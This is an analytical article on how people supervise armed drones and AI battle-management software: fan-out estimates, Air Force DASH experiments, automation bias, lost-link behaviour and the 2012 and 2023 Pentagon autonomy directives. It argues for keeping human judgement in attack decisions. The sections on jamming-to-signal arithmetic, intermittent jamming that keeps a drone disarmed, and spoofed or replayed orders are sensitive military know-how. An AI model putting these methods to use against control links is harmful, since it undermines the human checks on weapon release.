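Officials have described a stricter practice in tests. Major Trent McMullen, whose team flies the XQ-58s at Eglin, told the forum covered by Aerospace America that software must request permission before it takes a simulated shot. This applies even to programs trained by deep reinforcement learning, which learn tactics by trial and error. At the same event, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command said software can help identify threats and recommend attacks, but operators confirm that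 a target is hostile and authorise the weapon. He attributed this to Pentagon policy, though the policy's wording is looser.

A request for permission is a useful safeguard if the person answering it has enough time and information to refuse. The published accounts don't say what appears on the operator's screen, how long a permission lasts, or whether it covers one missile or several. The firing tests could not show how well operators make the decision, because they took place over closed ranges in California, where nobody had to work out whether the target was an airliner.

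### Australia and Turkey

Australia has tested controlling an uncrewed combat aircraft from a radar aircraft. In December 2025 an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing's Australian subsidiary, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile over the Woomera range in South Australia. By Boeing's account, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft took charge of the MQ-28 after take-off. A crewed F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data with the other two aircraft, and the E-7A's crew then authorised the MQ-28 to fire.

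This test included a handover and separated the crew who found the target from the person who approved the attack. The E-7A operator could concentrate on the decision while the fighter crew watched the target. But three aircraft had to exchange data, and an enemy who jammed the right link could have stopped the attack. The target was also a known drone on a cleared range, which made the decision to fire easy.

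At the end of November 2025, little more than a week before the Australian test, the Turkish company Baykar announced that its jet-powered combat drone, the Kızılelma, had shot down a target drone with a radar-guided missile. The Kızılelma found the target with its own radar, without data from a fighter. Baykar publicised the radar and the missile more than the arrangements for approving the shot. An aircraft that finds its own targets can keep working when its partners' links fail, but a controller who sees only that aircraft's data has no independent way to check what it has found.

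## How many aircraft and decisions can one person supervise?

A controller can check what one aircraft has found only if the others can manage without her for a while. Robotics researchers use a simple estimate, fan-out, of how many machines one person can handle. It needs two numbers. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it back to an acceptable state. The estimate is:

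number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft can safely fly for 60 seconds between instructions, and each instruction takes the operator 15 seconds. While one aircraft flies unattended, she has time to instruct four others, so she can supervise five in total.

### Where the formula comes from

The original version, from Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper *Fan-out*, has no "+1". It divides a robot's activity time, the time it makes useful progress after a command, by the interaction time. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while the person deals with it, as a car does while someone drives it. A factory robot that stands idle during set-up gives a lower figure, four in this example. An uncrewed aircraft falls between these cases because it never stops flying but may circle uselessly while the operator works out its next task.

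Neglect time and interaction time are both hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. This gave overestimates, because real users stepped in before a robot reached a dead end and set it short goals that they trusted it to reach. Interaction time includes deciding which robot needs help and remembering what that robot was doing, and both take longer when there are more robots. If adding a fifth aircraft raises interaction time from 15 seconds to 20, the estimate of how many aircraft one person can supervise falls to four. Crandall (2009) also considers the two times useful but insufficient by themselves.

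Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that an aircraft spends waiting for attention:

number of vehicles = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting before each instruction, the operator in the example can handle three aircraft instead of five.

The first formula also leaves her no spare time, because each aircraft needs 15 seconds out of every 75 and five aircraft use all 75. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three aircraft would keep this operator busy 60% of the time and four would keep her busy 80%, so three looks like the sensible number even before counting any waiting time.

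The extended formula is deliberately cautious, and its inventors call the result an upper limit, not a prediction. It treats two kinds of waiting alike: time lost because the operator hasn't noticed an aircraft's problem, and time when she is busy with another aircraft and so still getting work done. Six aircraft could each wait 15 seconds in a 90-second cycle and still get 15 seconds of attention each, although she would never rest. Whether such waits are acceptable depends on where the aircraft are, because a drone circling over friendly territory can wait but one flying towards a missile battery can't.

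### Twelve people and four simulated aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of them cadets or serving officers. Nine had flying experience, but none had operated uncrewed aircraft on real missions. After up to two hours of training, each person supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking air defences. The aircraft started with routes and targets, and the operator had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, which was seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. The operator also answered questions from a simulated superior.

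Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, and another showed it as a coloured timeline. A third also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended ways to relieve them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself when the simulation's rules of engagement allowed, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

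Problems that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. People forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threat area without redirecting it. In the busier session, counting all the waiting cut the estimated number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36% with the version of the software that had the veto, and by up to 67% with other versions.

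Those percentages are rough, because each version had three participants and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The evidence that noticing problems matters is more convincing, because unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting time in both sessions. This also means that a faster way of entering commands would not help much.

The veto is more worrying than its fairly good score suggests, because the aircraft attacks if the operator fails to notice the 30-second countdown. When the aircraft needs her approval, a missed request means it does not attack. The experiment measured delays, so automatic firing improved the score by removing one cause of them. A count of wrong attacks might have ranked the versions differently.

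### Five aircraft are easier than five attacks

The fan-out formula assumes that the vehicles are alike and work independently. CCAs in the same fight do not work independently, since one enemy formation can lead five of them to request permission to fire at once. If a proper check takes 60 seconds and each chance to attack lasts two minutes, the operator can check two requests properly and let three expire, or spend 24 seconds on each.

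Neglect time has no real equivalent in judging an attack. A better autopilot lets an operator leave an aircraft alone for longer, but it doesn't help her judge whether a contact is an airliner. Better sensors and search software may add to her work, because an aircraft that finds more possible targets will send more requests. Mistakes in attack decisions can also be harder to correct, since a missile launched at the wrong target may be impossible to stop, while an aircraft that drifts off course for half a minute can usually turn back.

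A claim that one person can "control" a dozen drones should specify the task. In the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one operator handled from one to 12 aircraft. The higher numbers are plausible for a routine search, but they don't indicate how many attacks one person can judge.

### A pilot with four or eight drones

Fighter pilots have a harder job than those 12 operators because they also have to look after their own aircraft. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a cockpit display that the German Aerospace Center designed with the help of fighter pilots. In its example, a pilot is managing eight drones in an attack on an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway. Planning software proposes two new plans, and the display compares them with the current one. Bars show success,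 objectives and risk, and icons turn yellow or red when something is wrong. The pilot can click on an icon for details.

This should make it quick to choose a plan, but the main figure can hide large differences between plans. In one illustration, a plan that meets 60% of its objectives at 80% risk has an expected success rate of 40%. This appears to be the average of 60 and 20, where 20 is 100 minus the risk. If so, a plan that met only 20% of its objectives at 40% risk would also score 40%. The pilot can see the difference in the bars underneath, but she would find it much harder to tell whether the software has estimated the risk correctly.

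*Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) reports on a workshop where German Air Force pilots tried a mock-up. The pilots liked the layout but found the risk display too detailed, and they wanted to see each drone's tasks on a map instead of in a text schedule. They also wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible, and they wanted an easy way to give them standing rules, such as keeping half of them within a certain distance of the fighter.

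The workshop collected opinions and did not measure workload or errors, and the team had yet to run its planned flight simulator test. The example mission in this paper gives each fighter four drones, but neither four nor eight comes from measuring what a pilot can manage.

Research on whether more automation helps is mixed. Ernst and colleagues cite a 2017 review of 27 papers on managing drone swarms, which found that higher automation seemed to improve both workload and operators' awareness of the situation. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues cite other work in which awareness got worse. Both findings can be true, because automation frees up time for operators to monitor the situation but also gives them less reason to monitor it.

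### The DASH experiments

Battle managers face the same problem on a larger scale because they direct many aircraft at once. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested software for them in two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which programmers build tools alongside the people who will use them. ExecutiveGov reports that in the first experiment, four companies and a military team wrote software to work out which actions against a contact were permissible, possible and desirable. Henley's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), quotes the colonel in charge as saying that machine support can greatly reduce decision time and improve decisions.

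In the second sprint, in July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team wrote software for choosing weapons to use against already identified targets. Battle managers did the task in 45-minute simulations, first without the software and then with it. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, one of them said the process took about ten minutes without the software and much less with it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and ranked them.

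The software was clearly much faster than people, but it is hard to say by how much because officials' figures do not match. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team runs the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. By his figures, the software was roughly 120 times faster but produced only about three times as many plans. The two officers may have been describing different tools or counting differently.

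It also made mistakes, at a rate Ohlund said was similar to people's. One company's recommendations were usable about 70% of the time, and he thought fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Claude's example of a bad plan was choosing an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. A battle manager who looks at the weather will catch that mistake in seconds, but an out-of-date identification is harder to catch because the plan built on it can look sound.

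In the third sprint, in September 2025, software and people each drew up whole courses of action, such as an air strike or a plan to move aircraft from a damaged base. The software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's plans.

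Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) why the contest was uneven. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems involving several services, an hour to solve them, and about 20 pages of reading beforehand. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified approximations of their usual systems and data. The company with the 97% tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its software could easily read. An experienced crew on its usual equipment would probably have done better than 48%, and the software might do worse if the data arrived late or disorganised, as often happens in war.

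The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the scorers, so it is hard to know how strict they were or whether they knew which plans came from software. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who came to like the tools, described some of their output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but needing more work.

The experiment's simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added its effects by hand. The experiment covered only the production of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Even with a success rate of 97%, a battle manager who accepts 20 plans without checking them has a 46% chance of accepting at least one bad one, if errors are independent.

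Edwards (2026) reported on 9 September 2026, in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, that the Air Force had finished another sprint. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a crew of Air Force and Space Force personnel, led by a Space Force member, that faced changes to the rules of engagement during the scenario. Dr Elizabeth Frost, who leads the work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that well-designed software could "free up an operator's cognitive resources". The laboratory collected data on each trial, which could make this sprint more useful than the earlier ones, but the account gives no figures for the results.

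### Accepting the machine's advice

None of these accounts reports how often battle managers noticed a bad recommendation. This matters because people tend to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias. An operator may approve a bad recommendation, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003 when their system mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

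The experiment by Cummings and Mitchell offers some related evidence. The group whose software recommended ways to relieve busy periods became fixated on perfecting the schedule, because advice that was often sound for one conflict could create another. They lost track of their aircraft as a result, and in the busier session the aircraft waited longer for attention than they did with the automatic-firing software. The group had only three members, and they paid the advice too much attention, which is not quite the same as failing to check it. Still, air forces should worry that software bought to save attention could take up more of it.

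People can also trust a machine too little. The War Zone mentions tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot was convinced an AI assistant would endanger him and switched it off before it could help. Olsen and Wood's users similarly gave capable robots short, cautious goals. People need to know which kinds of recommendation the software tends to get wrong, because a commander can't correct both too much trust and too little by telling them to trust it more, or less.

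Making the software more accurate may reduce bad decisions less than expected. Suppose 30 out of 100 recommendations are bad. A battle manager who sees a bad one every few minutes will probably stay alert, and if she catches 90% of them, three get through. An improved version makes only three bad recommendations in 100, but if she has stopped checking, all three get through. The improvement has saved her time, but it would prevent errors only if she kept checking.

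DASH could measure this fairly easily. The organisers could insert convincing but bad recommendations, without saying when, and count how many the battle managers approve. They could repeat the test at different workloads and late in a shift. They should also count the good plans that battle managers reject, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error. The results would be more useful than another comparison of speed, since few people doubt that a computer can list options faster than a person.

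### AI agents for commanders

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, is already going further than the DASH tools. On 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, it announced a project called Agent Network. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that AI agents, programs that can carry out several steps of a task by themselves, will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". The project builds on work by Palantir, whose technology underlies the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and by Lumbra, a smaller company. The US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners.

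The Department of War describes the project as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. MeriTalk reports that the project will begin with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", with people in supervisory roles. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project. According to Soldier Systems Daily (2026), that office became the Super Intelligence Office on 18 November.

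The department's announcement states that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This may be true of the final choice, but software that searches thousands of reports and shows a commander three options has already made most of the selection. Although she can reject any of the three, she can't ask about a fourth that she never saw, or easily discover that the software missed a report of a school beside one of the options she was shown. The announcement promises testing and oversight but gives no results. The revised US targeting doctrine, as quoted in the Bloomberg report on NDTV, warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

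### Approvals per minute

Whether tools like these improve judgement depends on how people use the time saved. The rate in the second DASH sprint was 20 problems an hour, or one every three minutes. If each problem took ten minutes without software, a single team would need more than three hours to deal with an hour's worth.

Suppose that software drafts a plan in a few seconds and one battle manager has to check it. She takes 30 seconds to confirm that the track is current and the identification still holds, 45 seconds to look for civilian and friendly aircraft nearby, 15 seconds to make sure that the weapon suits the target and the weather, and 30 seconds to ask someone with another sensor what they see. These times are invented, and a difficult case would take longer, but two minutes in total is not excessive for deciding whether to attack.

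At one request every three minutes, she is busy two-thirds of the time, just under the 70% at which performance starts to suffer. The software has done the laborious part, which gives her time to think. If her commander notices how quickly plans appear and sends her more targets, she will lose that time.

| Requests | Longest average check if she stays 70% busy | People needed for two-minute checks |
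|---|---|---|
| One every three minutes | 126 seconds | 1 |
| One a minute | 42 seconds | 3 |
| Two a minute | 21 seconds | 6 |
| Four a minute | About 10 seconds | 12 |

An operator who receives four requests a minute has time to read each recommendation and press a button, but not to assess it herself. Neither her excellent average response time nor the presence of a human in the loop for every attack shows that she exercised judgement.

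The table overstates what one person can supervise because it assumes that requests arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and the checks vary in length, the queueing model used earlier for a headquarters gives an average of six minutes from request to answer, even at one request every three minutes. In the tanker example, the whole interception had to fit into eight minutes. Battle managers also usually have more than one option to consider, and comparing three plans properly takes longer than checking one. The tools that produced 6,000 solutions in an hour were offering about 300 for each problem, so a battle manager would have to rely on the software's ranking and look at only the top two or three.

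The Air Force appears to want to use the extra speed for more attacks. In a Department of War account of the second sprint, Ohlund said the output gives commanders options "to execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". This is reasonable for a force facing a large attack, but it uses up the time the software was supposed to free for judgement. The Air Force can make more attacks and keep that time only if it adds people to do the checking or finds decisions that need less checking.

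Many decisions need less supervision. Software can track fuel, suggest which tanker to use or move a sensor without a person approving each step, if mistakes are easy to reverse. This gives the battle manager more time for decisions about weapon release. Software can also show the evidence for an identification, and how old it is, beside the recommended attack so that she doesn't have to search several screens. She still needs some evidence from outside the system that produced the recommendation, because otherwise she would be checking the software against its own output.

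Grouping requests so that one approval covers several targets is riskier. It can be reasonable for a volley of ballistic missiles, because few other things look like them. Grouping 12 trucks on different roads saves the same amount of time, but the supervisor may have looked at only one truck before approving all 12.

When requests still come too fast, the software should hold back the less urgent ones and let them expire without an attack. The commander could set the maximum rate beforehand, based on how long a check takes in exercises that include bad recommendations. Some real targets would escape. The commander could lift the limit for missiles heading towards a base, but should have to do so openly rather than leave the battle manager to keep up by checking less carefully.

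## What should an armed drone do when it loses its link?

Letting requests expire when a supervisor is busy works only if the requests can reach her. An armed drone that has lost its link cannot request approval, and nobody can call it off. Losing the link should therefore never give the drone more freedom to attack than it had before. It should normally hold its fire and wait, return to base, or carry out a useful task that does not require weapons. The main exception is a target that a person has already selected, if the evidence behind that choice is still recent enough to trust.

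### How contact fails

The best-known cause of a lost link is jamming, in which an enemy transmits noise on the controller's frequency until the drone's receiver cannot pick out the message. An enemy can also shoot down a relay aircraft or bomb a ground station. Terrain can break the link too, as when a drone drops behind a ridge to hide from radar and the ridge blocks the controller's signal.

Crews may also choose radio silence to hide their position. This is easier to manage than jamming because the commander knows when it will start and can give orders in advance. A silent drone can also keep listening, so an order to stop can still reach it.

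Deception can be harder to notice than a lost link. An enemy may send false navigation signals that make the drone miscalculate its position, or record a genuine order and transmit it again later. Encryption alone does not prevent a repeated order from being accepted, because the original came from the controller. The drone also has to check the order's number or time. False navigation signals are especially dangerous for a drone that must stay inside a marked zone, since it can cross the boundary while its software still places it inside.

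### Overpowering a radio link

Whether jamming works depends mainly on how strongly each signal arrives at the receiver. If both signals have a clear path and the drone's antenna receives equally well from every direction, the ratio of jamming to signal is:

J/S = (jammer's effective power / controller's effective power) × (controller distance / jammer distance)²

Effective power combines the transmitter's power with how tightly its antenna focuses that power towards the drone. Suppose the controller and the jammer have equal effective power, but the controller is 40 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 10 kilometres from it. The ratio of jamming signal to control signal at the drone is then (40/10)², or 16, which is about 12 decibels. The jammer has the advantage because it is closer, as it usually will be when a drone attacks something the enemy is defending.

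A directional antenna on the drone can reduce this advantage. If it picks up 100 times less power from the jammer's direction than from the controller's, the ratio falls from 16 to 0.16, and the order arrives about six times stronger than the jamming. This works well when the controller is behind the drone and the jammer is ahead, but badly when they lie in the same direction or there are more jammers than the antenna can block at once.

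Spread-spectrum radio uses a much wider band of frequencies than the message needs, following a code that only the transmitter and receiver share. The receiver uses the code to reassemble the message, while most of the jamming stays spread out. The gain is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate, so a link that sends 10,000 bits a second across 10 megahertz gains a factor of about 1,000. In the example, this cuts the effective ratio from 16 to 0.016.

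Suppose the receiver needs a signal ten times stronger than any remaining jamming. A jammer of equal power could block the link from up to 126 kilometres away without spreading, but only from within 4 kilometres of the drone with spreading. An enemy with 100 times the power could block the spread link from up to 40 kilometres away, but a transmitter that powerful is easier to find and attack.

The two directions of a link can fail separately, because the drone receives the orders and the controller receives the pictures. A jammer 10 kilometres beyond the drone is 50 kilometres from the controller, where the ratio is only 0.64 before any spreading. An operator may therefore see the drone heading for the wrong vehicle and be unable to stop it. The reverse can also happen, because video carries far more data than orders and so gains much less from spreading. If a strong jammer blocks the video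 but not the orders, the operator can still stop an attack but has little basis for approving one.

Satellite navigation is easier to jam than a link to a nearby controller because its signals travel about 20,000 kilometres. The signal from a jammer 10 kilometres away with the same effective power as the satellite would arrive four million times stronger. Special antennas and coded signals help too, but a plan for a lost link should not depend on satellite navigation working.

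### Deciding that the link is gone

Software can detect a lost link only by counting the messages that fail to arrive, so someone has to choose how many are too many. Suppose the controller sends a short signal every second and interference blocks half of them at random. A drone that declares the link lost after five misses in a row would do so about once a minute on average. Waiting for ten would reduce that to about once every 34 minutes, but a CCA flying at 15 kilometres a minute covers 2.5 kilometres in those ten seconds.

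The drone can use different thresholds for different actions. It can stop releasing weapons after two or three missed signals, because a short pause in firing is easy to reverse, and wait much longer before turning for home.

### Five possible responses

The table compares what a drone could do once its software has declared the link lost.

| Response | Military cost | Human judgement that remains | Main way it fails |
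|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The mission ends, and an enemy can send drones home by jamming them | People chose the route and landing place beforehand | False navigation leads the drone astray, or friendly air defences mistake it for an attacker |
| Wait | Fuel, time and exposure to enemy fire | The operator makes any decision to attack, if contact returns | The drone circles until the enemy shoots it down or its fuel runs low |
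| Continue without weapons | The target survives, and friendly aircraft lose the drone's firepower | People set the task and route | The task no longer helps, or crewed aircraft still expect the drone to shoot |
| Attack only a target a human has selected | New targets escape, and so may one that moves | A person judged this target and its surroundings, but some time ago | The surroundings have changed, or the drone picks out a similar object |
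| Search an area for a type of target and attack it | Lowest if the search works, though decoys can waste weapons | People chose the area, time and type | The drone attacks something that matches but that nobody has considered |

A drone can try these responses in sequence. It might climb to get a clear path to its controller, fly back to the last place where the link worked, circle there for five minutes, and then go home. Waiting there makes sense if a hill briefly blocked the signal, but not much sense if a jammer did, because the jammer may still be transmitting when the drone runs out of fuel.

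Continuing the mission without firing is often the best use of an expensive aircraft. A CCA that is not allowed to fire can still photograph an area, jam a radar, relay messages or draw enemy missiles away from a crewed fighter. But if the fighter pilot is counting on the CCA to shoot at an aircraft behind her, she needs to change her plan as soon as the link fails, and the CCA can't send her a warning. She should therefore know the CCA's rule in advance, so that when her own display shows the link as lost she can assume that the CCA has stopped shooting.

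Attacking a selected target resembles the earlier case of firing a cruise missile at a bunker. Some drones in Ukraine already steer themselves over the last stretch to a target their pilot has picked. Searching for a type of target is closer to launching a Harpy.

### Why an approval ages

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a missile launcher in a field after checking that no civilian vehicles are nearby. The drone then loses its link. Civilian vehicles enter the area at random, at an average rate of 0.5 an hour. The chance that at least one has arrived after t hours is 1 − e^(−0.5t), which is about 8% after 10 minutes and 39% after an hour.

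The launcher may not have moved, and the operator's decision may have been correct when she made it, but an hour later her evidence about the surroundings is much weaker. If the commander wanted to keep the chance of a vehicle arriving below 5%, the approval could last about six minutes. Beside a busier road, where six vehicles arrive every hour, it could last only about 30 seconds.

The model is crude because it counts vehicles that have already left, so it overstates the chance that one is there at impact. It also assumes vehicles arrive independently, whereas a nearby attack could send a whole village down the same road. The average rate comes from earlier observation and may be wrong on the day. But a commander who cannot estimate the rate even roughly has little reason to think an hour-old approval is safe.

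An approval can go out of date for other reasons too. The launcher's crew may surrender, friendly troops may reach the field, or the two governments may agree a ceasefire. The drone's camera might show the first two, but it can't show that a ceasefire has been agreed.

### Limits in place of a recall

An operator can cancel an attack when she learns something new, but only while the link works. Once it fails, whether the drone calls off an attack has to depend on limits set beforehand.

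The simplest limit on an approval is an expiry time, which should apply to the moment of impact. If an approval expires at 14:10, a missile with a three-minute flight has to leave the drone by 14:07. The drone should also keep time with its own clock, because false satellite signals can give it the wrong time and so extend the approval.

Limiting the area reduces the number of people who might wander into it. If vehicles are spread evenly and the commander halves the area, an average of 0.25 vehicles an hour will enter it instead of 0.5, and the chance of an arrival within an hour falls from 39% to 22%. Choosing a field away from the road may help more than shrinking the zone. How well the limit protects people outside the zone depends on how accurately the drone can work out its position.

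Restricting the type of target gives much less protection against ageing. It may stop the drone from attacking a bus it would otherwise mistake for a launcher, but it does not protect a bus parked beside a real launcher. To protect that bus, the drone has to examine the surroundings as well as the target.

Checking the area again with onboard sensors can make an old approval safer. Suppose the drone's camera and software would detect a civilian vehicle in the area 80% of the time. After an hour, the chance that one has arrived and the drone misses it is about 8%, the same as the chance of an arrival after ten minutes with no check. The detection rate has to come from tests in similar conditions, since smoke and poor light could make it much lower. When the drone cannot see properly, the safe rule is to hold fire. This has a real drawback, because an enemy can then protect the launcher with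 smoke, but a camera that detects nothing through a cloud of smoke gives no evidence that the area is clear.

A limit can also replace a recall by making an approval lapse unless somebody renews it. Jamming then stops the attack, whereas if the approval lasted until somebody cancelled it, jamming would prevent people from stopping the attack. If an operator must renew every five minutes, no approval in use is more than five minutes old, and in the launcher example the chance of a new arrival in that time stays at about 4%. She has to look at the scene again each time, however, because a program that renewed approvals automatically whenever the link worked would keep them valid without anyone checking.

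None of these measures can recall a weapon that has left the aircraft, unless the weapon has its own link. A commander should therefore give a drone authority to attack after losing contact only if she would be willing to launch it with no link at all. A Harpy's crew makes that decision at every launch, because they cannot control the weapon afterwards, but a commander who expects to approve each attack by radio may never have considered whether she would launch without a link.

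### Getting permission back

A failed link may return a few seconds later, perhaps because the enemy wants it to. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues that software should withdraw permissions as soon as the evidence for them fails but restore them slowly. Otherwise, a weapon near the threshold could switch repeatedly between allowed and forbidden to attack. An enemy could then influence when it fires by briefly pausing the jamming or letting one clear navigation signal through.

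Oktenli wants designers to state what evidence each action requires, and to tie any restored permission to the evidence that justified it. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a lorry, and the drone loses sight of it behind trees for 20 seconds. A lorry then comes out on the other side. If the software carries on with the approval, it is treating this as the same lorry, which is a new identification that no person has checked. Under Oktenli's rule, the approval would not carry over just because something similar had appeared.

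An enemy can also exploit slow recovery to keep a drone disarmed. If the drone needs 30 seconds of uninterrupted contact before it may fire again, a one-second burst of jamming every 25 seconds is enough. The jammer would be on for only 4% of the time, so it would use little power and be hard to locate. Oktenli recognises these advantages of intermittent jamming, but he worries mainly that it will let the drone regain permission to fire too early.

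Renewal by a person, which he offers as one option, deals with both problems better than a fixed delay does. The operator can send a renewal in the gap between two bursts, and the drone does not have to guess whether the link has recovered for good. But she still needs to see enough to judge the target. If she sees only fragments, the enemy has effectively taken away her ability to approve, even though her messages get through.

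Oktenli's article is an argument without test results, and he does not propose one recovery time for every weapon. He wants testers to jam a system and record its permissions second by second, to see whether they narrow when they should and whether they return too soon. He says a newer Pentagon manual already requires tests of autonomous weapons under electronic attack, so testers would be adding a measurement to tests they should be running anyway.

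### The American clause on lost communications

The Pentagon once had an explicit rule for this situation. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not choose and attack new targets by themselves "in the event of degraded or lost communications". Semi-autonomous weapons attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An administrative revision in 2017 kept the rule.

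The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) leaves it out. The table shows what happened to the passages most relevant to a lost link.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform choosing new targets after losing contact | An explicit requirement to design against it | No equivalent sentence |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
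| When a weapon cannot keep within those limits | Stop, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Stop, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| Causes of failure | Include jamming and degraded communications | Include jamming and degraded communications |
| What minimising failures means | No explanation | Reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives |

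When the new edition appeared, Garamone reported that the directive's core "remains unchanged". This is fair as a description of the whole text, but it omits the loss of a specific safeguard. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, went through the new edition paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He discusses the new wording of the paragraph that used to contain the safeguard but does not mention that the sentence was deleted.

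The new wording has some of the same effect. Under the 2023 text, semi-autonomous weapons avoid a special review by senior officials only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it would normally need the officials' approval before formal development and again before entering service. The 2012 rule also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside it, so the practical change is fairly small for a drone designed to behave this way.

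The deletion matters more for unintended behaviour. The 2012 sentence required the weapon to be designed not to choose new targets after losing contact, whatever mode it was supposed to be in. The 2023 paragraph is based on what the weapon is intended to do. If a fault made a semi-autonomous drone choose targets, the general requirement to minimise failures would apply, which allows an acceptable level of risk. Scharre also points out that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved properly, and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

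Other changes are stricter. Scharre concludes from the added limit on area that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". The change from "seek" to "obtain" also leaves less room for argument. If a drone with a broken link sends a request and gets no answer, somebody might claim that it has sought the operator's input, but it has not obtained that input and so must stop.

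A drone that loses its link has to stop its attack only if it cannot complete it within its limits. Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive allow a drone with ten minutes left on its approval and a selected target inside its zone to carry on. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so how much protection these limits give depends on the commander who chooses them.

The 2023 edition does settle the boundary between the last two responses in the earlier table. Under its definition, a specific target group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. A drone that attacks the formation its operator selected is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document.

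Jamming also makes it harder for a weapon to qualify as "operator-supervised". Weapons in this category can avoid the senior review when used for certain kinds of defence. By definition, operators must be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage, even when it fails, and jamming counts as a cause of failure. A drone that operators can stop only through a single radio link would have trouble meeting that definition.

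The text may change again. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update by 3 September, and CSIS reports that it also requires a review every year afterwards. The memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Restoring the 2012 sentence would be a simple way to address part of his concern, although a drone could still finish an attack on a target an operator had selected, and senior officials could still approve exceptions.

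### More autonomy or stricter limits?

Jamming is an obvious reason to let drones decide more for themselves. If every drone stops attacking when it loses contact, an enemy can protect a missile launcher by parking a jammer beside it. BAE Systems, which sells guided weapons and would profit from this conclusion, argues that weapons must be able to carry out their missions with little contact after launch because enemies will disrupt communications. The problem is real, though, because a force that cannot attack the launcher with drones may have to send a crewed aircraft or leave the launcher free to fire.

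Air forces give people more authority when they are cut off, as when an air defence battery loses contact with headquarters. A drone should get less because losing the link removes the only person who could intervene, whereas the battery still has someone who can make the decision.

Some official arguments for autonomy would apply even if every link worked. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a statement in the revised American targeting doctrine that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". An air force can give drones limited permission to finish an attack under jamming without accepting that argument.

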